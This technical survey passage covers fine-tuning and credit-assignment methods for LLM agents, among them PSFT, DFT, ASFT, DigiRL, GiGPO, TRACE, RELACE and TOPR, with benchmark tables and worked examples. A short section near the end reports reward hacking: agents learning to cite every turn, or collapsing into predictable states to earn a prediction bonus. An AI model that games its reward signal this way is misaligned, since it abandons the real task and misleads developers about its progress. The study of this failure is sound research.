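The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on long mathematical solutions for about ten epochs. Entropy dropped sharply after each epoch under ordinary fine-tuning, a sign of overfitting, but stayed smooth under PSFT. The table shows Qwen's scores, including a comparison with iw-SFT. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and IFEval tests whether it follows precise instructions.

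| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 8.8 | 66.1 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.1 | 23.0 | 63.1 | 54.4 |
| Ordinary, lower learning rate | 21.3 | 22.5 | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| iw-SFT, separate token weights | 17.6 | 20.3 | 63.7 | 43.9 |
| PSFT | 19.4 | 22.0 | 67.2 | 73.0 |
| PSFT, higher learning rate | 22.5 | 22.9 | 66.6 | 71.3 |

Models trained with PSFT learned about as much mathematics as those trained with ordinary fine-tuning and kept much more of their ability to follow instructions. Lowering the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning also preserved most of that ability, so overly large steps caused a large part of the damage. PSFT also gave later reinforcement learning a better starting point. After GRPO, the Qwen model trained with PSFT averaged 53.3 on mathematics and 64.1 on other tasks, compared with 52.4 and 59.9 for the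 one trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

iw-SFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on three of the four tests. This was the variant with separate token weights, so it doesn't settle how well whole-trajectory weights would have done, but it is poor evidence for importance weighting as a general improvement.

### Drift and anchoring

Weights that depend on the model's own probabilities can create a feedback loop, as in *dynamic fine-tuning* (DFT), from *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). DFT multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. This changes the usual gradient, ∇p/p, to ∇p, so very unlikely tokens no longer dominate training. Wu, Zhou and colleagues weight each token separately because weights for whole trajectories are numerically unstable. On five mathematics benchmarks, DFT raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average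 score from 15.9 to 31.6, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it only to 18.0.

Suppose the data contain two equally correct solutions to a task, A in 60% of cases and B in 40%. The ordinary likelihood objective is highest when the model produces A 60% of the time and B 40%. DFT in effect maximises 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), where p is the probability of A, and this is highest at p = 1. Because A is more common, it gains probability, which increases its weight and raises its probability further, until B disappears. Exact importance weights avoid this loop because they divide by π_old, but they do not return the model to 60% and 40% if it drifts by chance.

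Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, blame this kind of drift for DFT's uneven results. When they trained a model on medical questions, DFT moved far from the base model and its accuracy fell. Their remedy, ASFT, adds a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The base model comes first in the divergence, so the penalty grows without limit as the new policy's probability of doing something the base model sometimes does approaches zero. In the example, if the base model chooses A and B equally often and λ = 0.05, training settles at about 89% for A and 11% for B. Reversing the order of the two policies worked less well in the paper's tests.

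The table shows average scores on three kinds of task. The medical and coding models started from LLaMA-2-7B with 10,000 training examples, and the mathematics models from Qwen2.5-7B with 100,000.

| Training | Medicine | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 19.2 | 26.4 |
| Ordinary with KL penalty | 31.0 | 19.2 | not tested |
| iw-SFT | 33.0 or 36.3 | not tested | 25.7 |
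| DFT | 29.2 | 26.0 | 19.8 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 30.5 | 27.0 |

The paper gives two medical averages for iw-SFT, one below ordinary fine-tuning and one above it. ASFT has the highest average in every column, although with 30,000 mathematics examples it scored 27.2 against DFT's 27.7. The KL penalty did not help ordinary fine-tuning here or in the PSFT experiments, which fits the explanation that the penalty mainly counteracts DFT's feedback loop.

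The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. Zhu, Su and colleagues present a proof that DFT's lower bound on the expected reward is tighter than that of ordinary fine-tuning. However, they drop terms that do not depend on the policy but differ between the two bounds, so the proof does not establish which bound is tighter.

### How much to reuse

Training with fixed weights is stable but optimizes an outdated objective. Exact ratios correct this, but on long trajectories a few samples can dominate the update. Clipping, smoothing and separate token weights reduce this noise but make the correction less exact. None of the language-model experiments above used agents that act over many turns, where the ratios would usually be more extreme.

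Sampling more often avoids the problem. In Chaudhry's counting experiment, splitting the same number of samples into three rounds worked better than drawing them all at the start. Sampling more often can also be a better use of computing time than iw-SFT. In tests by Zhu, Su and colleagues, iw-SFT took 8.3 hours and 100 gigabytes of memory, while ordinary fine-tuning took half an hour and 39 gigabytes. A developer could choose ordinary fine-tuning and use the time saved to collect new attempts, unless the environment is slow or expensive to run. ASFT added only 24% to the training time, but it needed 88 gigabytes because it keeps a copy of the base model in memory.

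If the developer can't collect new attempts yet, they can limit the number of epochs. They can also set aside some successful trajectories and track how much their average log-probability changes from its value under π_old. With rewards of 0 and 1, this change estimates G, the quantity in the lower bounds. When it starts to fall while the training trajectories keep becoming more likely, the model is memorising, and further passes are likely to do harm. The developer still needs to test the pass rate on new tasks, because G can fall while the agent improves.

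Restarting training from the base model each round, as AgentEvol does, removes what the model memorised in earlier rounds. The old trajectories still come from earlier agents, so restarting works best when combined with fresh trajectories from the latest agent.

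## Credit assignment over many turns and tokens

However fresh the data, each trajectory has only one score. Written out by turn, its contribution to the training objective is

$$r(\tau)\log\pi(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\tau)\,\log\pi(h_t,a_t\mid u,c_{t-1}).$$

The same reward weights every token the agent wrote, so training on a successful attempt also reinforces its wrong clicks. A failed attempt adds nothing, even if its first clicks were good. The problem of working out which actions deserve the reward is called *credit assignment*.

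Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, collected Qwen3-8B's trajectories on two multi-turn tool-use benchmarks and had a stronger model mark the errors. About 84% of the trajectories contained an error, and 19% of all steps were wrong. The agent later recovered from 19% of the wrong steps. These figures cover both successful and failed trajectories, so they don't show how many successful ones contain errors. But an error that the agent recovers from can easily end up in a successful trajectory, and then in the training data.

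### Right on average but noisy

Uniform weights are unbiased because the rewards of attempts that take action a in state s average to Q(s, a), the weight in the exact update. With unlimited attempts, an action that makes no difference would keep its old probability.

When there are few attempts, a policy can easily learn preferences that arose by chance. Suppose a task involves 40 choices between two options. The agent picks each option half the time, and only one of the choices affects whether it succeeds. A developer collects 25 successful trajectories and trains the policy until it matches their choice frequencies exactly. All 25 contain the right option at the decisive choice, so its probability rises from 50% to 100%, as it should. The other 39 choices should stay at 50%, but in a sample of 25, the share of each option varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. At any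 given irrelevant choice, there is a 4.3% chance that one of the options appears in at least 72% of the trajectories. This happens at 1.7 of the 39 choices on average, and the policy learns these preferences as if they had contributed to the success.

The smaller deviations also add up. In the vector of changes to the 40 probabilities, the decisive choice has a component of 50 points. The components for the 39 irrelevant choices have a combined length of about 10 × √39 = 62 points, so the update contains more noise than signal.

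In this example, the accidental preferences only make the agent less varied. They do more damage when a choice slightly affects the chance of success. Suppose one option leads to success 45% of the time and the other 55%. The last column of the table shows how often the worse option appears in most of the successes by chance, which causes training to make that option more likely.

| Successful trajectories | Typical drift of an irrelevant choice | Combined drift of 39 | Chance of reinforcing the worse option |
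|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 62 points | 31% |
| 100 | 5 points | 31 points | 13% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 16 points | 2% |

An agent with ten times as many choices needs about ten times as many successes for the same ratio of signal to noise. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, give this as the reason a single outcome reward becomes less useful as trajectories grow longer. Drift in irrelevant choices also accumulates over rounds, because each round samples from a policy that already has the last round's accidental preferences. If each round has 25 successes and the policy fits them completely, an irrelevant choice loses half of its variance in about 17 rounds.

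### Long trajectories and repeated actions

The log-likelihood of a trajectory is a sum over its tokens, so a longer trajectory contributes more terms. If an agent solves a task once in 200 tokens and once in 2,000, the long attempt supplies 91% of the terms. The method's derivation requires this sum, but it means that long attempts dominate the gradient and its noise, and some of them are long only because the agent kept repeating steps without making progress.

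A common alternative is to divide each trajectory's loss by its number of tokens. Two trajectories with the same reward then have the same total weight, but if one is ten times longer, each of its tokens counts a tenth as much. Dividing by the length L also changes the target by replacing the weight r with r/L, so the policy moves towards trajectories with a high reward per token.

Averaging over the turns of each attempt, instead of summing, can reduce needless repetition. Suppose an agent on a results page either opens the right product or reloads the page, each with probability 1/2, until it opens the product. Every attempt succeeds, so the reward doesn't penalize reloading. If training sums over turns, half of the recorded actions are reloads, and the fitted policy still reloads half the time. If it averages over the turns of each attempt, the probability of reloading falls to 1 − ln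 2, or 31%, because each reload gets less weight in an attempt with many reloads.

But averaging also discourages useful work. Suppose an agent checks the product details in half of its attempts, and checking raises the pass rate from 60% to 90% but doubles the length of the attempt. Summing raises the probability of checking to 60%, while averaging lowers it to 43% and makes the agent worse.

Length also matters within a trajectory. A thought can be 50 words long while the command after it is a single click, so most of the loss comes from the thoughts. Li and Cai average over the tokens in each step, then over the steps in each trajectory, then over trajectories, so that a short step counts as much as a long one in the same trajectory.

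*CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar trade-off in the probability ratios that correct for changes in the policy. If the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently, their sum over a 100-token action has ten times the standard deviation of a single token's, so a fixed limit on the ratio mostly affects long actions. Their average has only a tenth of the single-token standard deviation, so long actions rarely reach the limit. Dividing the sum by √L, where L is the number of tokens, keeps the standard deviation the same at every length, and gave the most even results in a simulation. As with smoothing, the correction is then only approximate.

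### Learning the value of a turn

Choosing how to handle length does not separate good actions from bad ones. For that, each turn needs its own weight:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \,\log\pi(h_t,a_t\mid u,c_{t-1}).$$

The weights can come from a value network. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou et al., 2024) trained one for an agent that operates Android phones. The agent, a vision-language model with 1.3 billion parameters, sees screenshots and taps, swipes or types. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each attempt succeeded, with an average error of 2.8% compared with human judges. The value network learned from these outcomes to estimate V(s), the probability of eventual success from a given screen.

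With a maximum of H turns and a final reward r of 0 or 1, DigiRL estimates the advantage of an action as

$$A_t = \lambda^{H-t}\,r + \left(1-\lambda^{H-t}\,r\right)\left[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right].$$

The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so the actual outcome affects A most in the last few turns. In earlier turns, A depends mainly on whether the action improved the predicted chance of success. DigiRL keeps an action if A is above 1/H and drops it otherwise, then trains on the kept actions by ordinary likelihood. Each turn therefore gets its own weight of 0 or 1, instead of sharing one weight with the whole attempt.

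For example, with H = 10 and λ = 0.5, suppose the agent opens the wrong page at turn 5 of a successful attempt, and V falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The advantage is about −0.07, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so training skips this action even though the attempt succeeded. A later action that raises V from 0.4 to 0.7 easily passes the threshold.

The formula could also keep good actions from failed attempts, where it reduces to the change in V. In practice, DigiRL first selects the attempts with the highest reward relative to the predicted success rate of their task, which favours successes on hard tasks. When training on its initial fixed dataset, it uses only successful attempts.

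The table compares DigiRL with filtered behavioural cloning on 96 test instructions from each of two sets. Both methods trained on an initial dataset and then on new attempts.

| Training | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations only | 14.6% | 17.7% |
| Filtered behavioural cloning | 61.5% | 57.8% |
| DigiRL | 71.9% | 67.2% |

Turn weights account for only part of DigiRL's lead of about 10 points. In tests that removed one part at a time, Bai and colleagues attribute an improvement of about 12% to the turn-level advantages, and they found that selecting informative tasks sped up learning by about 25%. The hard filter performed about as well as carefully tuned exponentiated advantages. DigiRL's most consistent improvement over agents trained on demonstrations was in recovering from its own mistakes. One of those other agents opened voice input by accident and never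 exited it.

### Choosing among actions the agent did not take

V can score an action only after the agent has taken it, using the screen that followed. *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead learns Q(s, a), which scores any proposed action before the agent tries it.

Digi-Q learns Q by *temporal-difference learning*. The target for Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the next screen's value. Many attempts pass through similar screens, so this estimate depends less on how any one attempt ended. Digi-Q first trains a vision-language model to predict whether an action will visibly change the screen. It then freezes the model's parameters and trains only a small network on top of it to learn the values.

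For each screen in the dataset, Digi-Q samples 16 possible actions from a cloned policy. It trains the agent to imitate the action with the highest Q, provided that Q is also above V. That action gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. The imitated action may be one that nobody tried on that screen. The table shows the results on the same kinds of test task. The methods in every row but the last learned from fixed data.

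| Training | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that collected the data | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Filtered behavioural cloning | 54.5% | 43.8% |
| DigiRL | 59.0% | 47.6% |
| Digi-Q | 71.2% | 58.0% |
| DigiRL with new attempts | 74.5% | 57.3% |

Digi-Q beat filtered cloning by 14 to 17 points and roughly matched the version of DigiRL that collected new attempts. On fixed data, DigiRL beat cloning by only about 4 points, with standard deviations of similar size.

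Another experiment kept the learned Q the same and changed only how the policy used it. On web shopping, advantage-weighted regression on the recorded actions scored 19.4%, below the 25.0% of the policy that collected the data. A policy-gradient method reached 37.5%, and imitating the best of 16 candidates reached 58.0%. Bai and colleagues suggest that advantage-weighted regression stays too close to the old policy. This could explain why it failed to improve, but not why it got worse, and by their own measure the regression policy had moved almost as far from the old policy as Digi-Q's had. The result agrees with the earlier robot experiments, where weighted regression also made poor use of a learned value function.

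Training the Q-function directly on the final outcomes of attempts, instead of by temporal differences, lowered Digi-Q's score from 58.0% to 37.5% because the resulting value estimates were much noisier.

Temporal-difference learning also struggles with long sequences, because each value estimate relies on the next one and their errors accumulate. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with a simulated combination lock, where one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 steps, a learner that looked one step ahead deteriorated faster than one that looked 64 steps ahead. On simulated robot tasks, standard methods often stopped improving far below full success, even with a billion recorded steps, and larger networks did not solve the problem. These were not language agents, but the result favours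 estimating values once per turn instead of once per token, since a trajectory may have thousands of tokens but only 20 turns.

### Comparing actions from the same state

A developer can also estimate credit without a value network by comparing the outcomes of different actions taken in the same situation. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called GiGPO that does this. The agent attempts a task eight times from the same starting point. GiGPO then finds every environment state that occurs more than once, such as a page of search results, and groups the actions that the agent took there. It matches individual states, such as pages or rooms, because they often recur, while complete histories almost never do.

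GiGPO calculates the discounted return that followed each action, which is the final reward multiplied by γ for every turn of delay. It subtracts the group's average and may also divide by the standard deviation. The result is the step advantage A^S. Adding it to the usual advantage of the whole attempt, A^E, gives the weight

$$w_t = A^E(\tau) + \omega\,A^S(a_t),$$

where ω is 1 in the experiments.

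Feng and colleagues illustrate this with two WebShop attempts. In one, the agent opens the wrong item, returns to the results page, opens the right item and succeeds. In the other, it goes to the next page of results and fails. If γ = 0.95 and the agent buys the right item immediately after opening it, the three actions on the results page compare as follows.

| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Difference from average |
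|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the wrong item, then return | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The credits rank the actions correctly, but the detour still gets positive credit because the group contains a worse action, the failed attempt. Without that attempt, the detour's credit would be −0.05. Discounting separates the detour from the right choice, since both would have a return of 1 if γ were 1.

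GiGPO is a policy-gradient method with some negative weights, so it is best compared with GRPO, which uses only the advantage of the whole attempt. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GiGPO raised the success rate from GRPO's 72.8% to 86.1% on ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 67.4% on WebShop. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the gains were 12.6 and 9.1 points. Removing either of GiGPO's two advantages made the results clearly worse. Grouping and comparing the states added only about half a second to an iteration of about six minutes.

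Group sizes also show how much the agent repeats itself. Early in training on ALFWorld, over 20% of the groups contained ten or more visits to the same state across only eight attempts, partly because of loops and invalid commands. Late in training, most groups had six to eight visits, about one per attempt. In environments where states rarely repeat, GiGPO has little to compare, and if none repeat, it becomes GRPO.

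### Lucky actions in small groups

Small groups bring back the noise that these comparisons are meant to reduce. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a state that the agent reached in eight attempts. It took action A seven times and succeeded six times, and it took action B once and succeeded. A is probably the better action, even though B has the higher observed success rate. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the best estimates are 78% for A and 67% for B.

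GiGPO subtracts the average of 0.875 from each of the eight outcomes and divides by the standard deviation. Without discounting, each success gets an advantage of +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. A's advantages average −0.05 and B's is +0.38, so GiGPO favours B even though B was tried only once and may have succeeded by luck.

Li and colleagues call this *divergent anchor bias*. It becomes more common as an agent improves, because the agent usually takes the same action and tries the alternatives only once. The share of repeated states with this imbalance rose from 9% to 28% during training, and GiGPO's rewards oscillated in the later stages.

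Their method, ECPO, first averages the returns of each action and moves the averages of rare actions towards the state's overall average. It then estimates how much of the variation in returns comes from the choice of action and multiplies the step advantage by that fraction. In this example, the choice explains only 2% of the variation, so the step advantage almost disappears, leaving mostly the advantage of the whole attempt. Most of the reduction comes from this second correction, because ECPO divides the adjusted averages by their standard deviation, which largely restores the lead B lost in the first.

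With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ECPO scored 5.2 points higher than GiGPO on ALFWorld and 7.3 points higher on WebShop. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 points.

### Progress towards a known answer

When the correct answer is known during training, a language model can measure progress towards it. *TRACE*, a 2026 method for search agents that is unrelated to the system of the same name for explaining changes in data, does this with a frozen copy of the starting model. After each tool call, the copy reads the trajectory so far and calculates the average log-probability per token, ℓ, of the correct answer. The remaining gap is d = −ℓ + 0.1, and the credit for the next turn is

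$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

Halving the gap earns a credit of log 2, or 0.69, whether the answer was nearly certain or still unlikely. Suppose the gap starts at 4. A search returns only links and leaves the gap at 4, for a credit of 0. Opening the right page reduces it to 1, for a credit of 1.39. Repeating a search leaves it at 1, for a credit of 0. A misleading page then raises it to 2, for a credit of −0.69. The total is 0.69, the logarithm of the ratio of the initial gap to the final gap, so the agent can't earn more by adding unnecessary turns.

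The first search deserves some credit, though, because it found the link to the right page. The method therefore replaces each turn's credit with a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two turns. This raises the search's credit from 0 to 0.45, but the total credit no longer depends only on the first and last gaps. Each turn's final weight is the advantage of the whole attempt plus a fifth of the turn's credit, and the last turns also get an extra share of the outcome.

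The table shows average accuracy on four search benchmarks for two Qwen3 models, which started reinforcement learning without a cloning stage.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| GiGPO | 26.5 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 34.0 | 38.1 |

Likelihood-based credit added about 5 points to GRPO at both sizes, while GiGPO's state comparisons lowered the average by about 3 points. The comparisons GiGPO did make may have been misleading, because if search agents only had too few repeated states, it should have matched GRPO. But the controlled tests were generally single training runs, so some of the difference could be chance. In *CAPO*'s tests with a smaller Qwen3 model, GiGPO beat GRPO on three sets of questions that required several searches.

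Turn credit worked best as a supplement. On one benchmark, where GRPO scored 30.0, increasing the weight of turn credit raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 35.6, but increasing it further lowered accuracy to 31.1. Spreading credit over too many later turns reduced accuracy to 28.9, below GRPO. The measure also requires a short, known answer. It is much less clear that the probability of one particular program would measure a coding agent's progress, because many different programs can solve the same task.

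### Judging an action in hindsight

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses likelihoods without a known answer. After an attempt ends, the policy that produced it scores each action twice. The first score is the action's likelihood in its original context. The second is its likelihood when the context also includes the final observation, which shows how the attempt turned out. The ratio of the second score to the first is above 1 if the action is more likely once the outcome is known.

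With rewards of 0 or 1, the exact reward-weighted update multiplies an action's probability by a ratio of the same form, whose numerator is the true probability of the action given success. A language model that could calculate this probability correctly would need only one attempt to find an action's weight. But the model only judges how plausible the action looks after reading the outcome. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their scores as measures of relevance, not causal contribution.

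RELACE divides each ratio by the average ratio in the trajectory, limits extreme values, and multiplies the result by the action's discounted return. It then compares the results among actions taken from the same state, as GiGPO does, and adds the advantage of the whole attempt. In successful attempts, it sets negative step advantages to 0. This protects useful actions from noisy comparisons, but also removes the additional penalty for actions that did waste steps.

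The table shows success rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Chakrabarti and Indurthi took their figures for GRPO and GiGPO from other published work.

| Method and source | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, from Feng and colleagues | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO, from Feng and colleagues | 86.1% | 67.4% |
| GRPO, from Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 77.9% | 71.4% |
| GiGPO, from Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 90.9% | 73.8% |
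| RELACE | 96.4% | 79.4% |

RELACE has the highest scores, and it also led with the 7-billion-parameter model. But the two WebShop results for GRPO differ by almost 15 points, which is more than RELACE's lead over either method in the newer figures. GiGPO's advantage over GRPO on WebShop shrinks from about 11 points to 2.5. Differences of a few points between separately trained systems are therefore weak evidence that one way of assigning credit is better.

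When RELACE adjusted the return of the action being evaluated but not the returns used for comparison, its WebShop success rate fell sharply to 60.9%, below GiGPO and GRPO in the newer figures.

### Small signals that take over training

An agent can also learn to pursue the credit signal instead of the task. Yin and colleagues let the agent identify its important turns by citing them when it summarises a long history. An agent rewarded this way could cite every turn, so their method checks each citation against other attempts at the same task. A cited turn in a successful attempt earns extra credit unless the agent also cited a similar turn in failed attempts. Turns cited repeatedly, but only in failed attempts, receive a larger penalty. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method scored 8.5 points higher than the best competing method on a difficult search benchmark.

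*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a much worse failure. Agents trained with GRPO received a bonus at each step when their predictions of the next observation became more accurate. The bonuses could change the total reward of an attempt by at most 0.1, while success in ALFWorld was worth 10. All 11 runs that kept both this bonus and GRPO's usual scaling still collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents learned to stay in situations they could predict almost perfectly, and their success rate fell to about zero.

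The cause was the division by the standard deviation. When every attempt at a task fails, the attempts' rewards differ only in the bonuses and the small penalties for invalid commands. Suppose four failed attempts earn total bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Standardising turns these into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, which are as large as the advantages from real successes and failures. Bonuses ten times smaller would produce the same numbers. Wang tried three bonus sizes over a tenfold range, and the agents collapsed each time. Removing only the division brought performance back to the level of training without the bonus.

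Reward-weighted likelihood has the same weakness if a developer adds a bonus and then divides each reward by the average for its task. On a task that the agent never solves, the division cancels the size of the bonus, so even if the bonuses are small, the agent learns to imitate the failures with the highest ones. A developer can prevent this by normalising only the task reward and adding the turn credit afterwards, as *TRACE* does.

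## Learning only from successes, compared with policy-gradient training

GRPO makes failed attempts less likely, whereas reward-weighted likelihood gives no weight to attempts with a reward of 0. Most agents fail often, so ignoring failures may waste useful data. How much this hurts training depends largely on whether the attempts come from the current policy or an older one.

### Why failures don't change the expected first step

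As noted earlier, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the expected direction of the first step unchanged. The reason is that probabilities sum to one, so ∇log π(τ) averages zero when the attempts come from the current policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(\tau)] = \sum_\tau \nabla p_\pi(\tau) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Scoring successes as 1 and failures as 0 gives the gradient of the pass rate. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 doubles the gradient's length without changing its direction. Scoring successes as 0 and failures as −1 also gives the original gradient, even though the agent then learns only from failures. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an idealised version of GRPO.

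In the earlier server example, the agent chooses equally often between a main server that responds 60% of the time and a mirror that responds 30% of the time. If a single parameter, the log-odds of choosing the main server, controls the choice, the gradient of log π is 0.5 for attempts with the main server and −0.5 for attempts with the mirror.

| Attempt | Probability | Gradient of log π | Contribution, successes scored 1 | Contribution, failures scored −1 |
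|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main server, success | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Main server, failure | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.100 |
| Mirror, success | 0.15 | −0.5 | −0.075 | 0 |
| Mirror, failure | 0.35 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Sum | | | 0.075 | 0.075 |

The main server has more successes and the mirror has more failures, so both columns favour the main server. They favour it by the same amount only on average, and only until the policy changes.

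### What it costs to ignore failures

With few attempts, the scoring rule affects how noisy the gradient is. The table shows the average squared weight of an attempt, which roughly measures the noise if the gradient of log π is about equally large for every attempt. The scores ½ and −½ are 1 and −1 halved, so that the expected gradient matches the other rows.

| Scores for success and failure | Pass rate 10% | Pass rate 50% | Pass rate 90% |
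|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0 and −1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| ½ and −½ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0, minus the average | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The rarer outcome on a task is more informative, so ignoring failures does more harm when the agent usually passes. It then makes the gradient ten times as noisy as subtracting the average reward would. When the agent usually fails, ignoring failures adds almost no noise and is much better than scoring every failure as −1.

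Training only on successes leaves hard tasks underrepresented in the data. Chaudhry had a model attempt 100 counting problems 192 times each and kept 7,961 correct answers. The 34 hardest problems supplied 595 of them, and five problems supplied none. GRPO also gives the model nothing to learn from when a whole group of attempts fails, but it makes the same number of attempts each time it draws a problem and gives rare successes more weight. A developer who filters for successes could do something similar by limiting how many to keep from each problem.

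Failed attempts can also contain useful actions. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* reports a manual check of 20 failed trajectories, in which at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. The method uses another language model to mark the bad steps and trains the agent on the rest, so the agent learns from failed attempts without negative weights.

Ignoring failures is a bigger disadvantage when the agent trains on the same data repeatedly. In the server example, the policy that best fits the successes alone chooses the main server two thirds of the time, and further passes do not change this. With failures scored as −1, the total weight is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 for the main server and 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.20 for the mirror. Training on these weights keeps raising the probability of choosing the main server towards 100%, which is the best policy. Including failures therefore lets the agent improve more before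 it has to collect new attempts.

### Why negative weights are unstable on old data

Negative weights have no natural stopping point. With scores of 1 and −1, the objective on a fixed dataset is

$$\sum_{\text{successes}} \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\log\pi(\tau) \;-\; \sum_{\text{failures}} \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\log\pi(\tau).$$

The second sum makes the objective grow without limit as the probability of any failure approaches zero. Suppose a failure had a probability of 0.1 under the old policy. Each time training halves its probability, the objective rises by 0.1 × log 2 = 0.069. This is true even when the probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, which can improve the pass rate by at most 0.05 percentage points. A fixed dataset still includes the failure in every epoch, although fresh sampling would hardly ever produce it at that point.

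With only two servers, lowering the probability of failures does no harm, because all the probability taken from the mirror goes to the main server. But a language model has very many alternatives, including meaningless text that appears in none of the attempts, and lowering the probability of failures does not determine which alternatives become more likely.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* introduces TOPR, which reduces the weight of a failure as the model becomes less likely to produce it:

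$$\sum_{\text{successes}} \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,r(\tau)\nabla\log\pi(\tau) \;+\; \sum_{\text{failures}} \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,\min\!\left(\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)},\,1\right) r(\tau)\nabla\log\pi(\tau).$$

Here r is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. When the probability of the failure in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.001, its weight falls to a hundredth of what it was. The paper proves that the objective has an upper limit with this weighting, and that any fixed minimum weight on failures would remove the limit.

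| Method | Factor for successes | Factor for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Success-only training | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE without correction | 1 | 1 |
| Full importance sampling | π/π_old | π/π_old |
| Truncated importance sampling | π/π_old, at most 1 | π/π_old, at most 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | π/π_old, at most 1 |

Truncating the ratio reduces the noise of full importance sampling, but good solutions that the model has become unlikely to produce get little weight, so the model relearns them slowly. TOPR avoids this by always giving successes their full weight, as ordinary fine-tuning does. In the server example, repeated training with TOPR settles at an 82% probability of choosing the main server, for a pass rate of 54.5%, compared with 50% when training on the successes alone.

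### TOPR on mathematics problems

The main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It attempted each of the 7,473 school mathematics problems in GSM8K's training set 16 times, and each of 7,500 harder competition problems from MATH 32 times. Each method then trained the model for one pass over the attempts, with no KL penalty.

On GSM8K, uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs did not state an answer in the required form. PPO made little progress because its clipping rule soon excluded most of the attempts. DPO did better but remained well below TOPR. Training on successes alone was stable but ended with substantially lower accuracy than TOPR. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the starting model's accuracy.

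Part of TOPR's gain came from teaching the model to give its answer in the required format. Of the four methods that use failures, only TOPR greatly reduced invalid outputs. This is a real improvement, but it's easier to achieve than better reasoning, and a model that already follows the format might gain less from TOPR.

Training worked best when successes had only about 10–20% of the total initial weight, on both GSM8K and MATH. If half of the attempts succeed, each failure should therefore start with four to nine times the weight of each success. The usual practice of subtracting the average reward always splits the total weight equally between successes and failures. However, the failures' initial share of about 80–90% overstates their influence, because TOPR reduces their weight during training.

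The paper also tested a sampling rule that keeps only one success per problem and fills the rest of the dataset with failures. Over several rounds on GSM8K, this rule reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for random selection. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where each of the few successes was valuable.

The solutions in these experiments had at most 512 tokens, but an agent's trajectory can be much longer. The ratio for a long trajectory falls almost to zero after a small change in the policy, so TOPR could quickly become success-only training. Applying the ratio to each turn might help, but the proof covers only whole trajectories.

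### Comparisons on single-answer problems

When the data are fresh, learning from failures may matter much less. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the current model made four attempts at each of 1,024 problems. RAFT, a form of filtered behavioural cloning, trained only on the correct answers. RAFT++ did the same but used token probability ratios and PPO's clipping rule to correct for changes in the policy during the iteration. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks.

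| Method | Learns from failures | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
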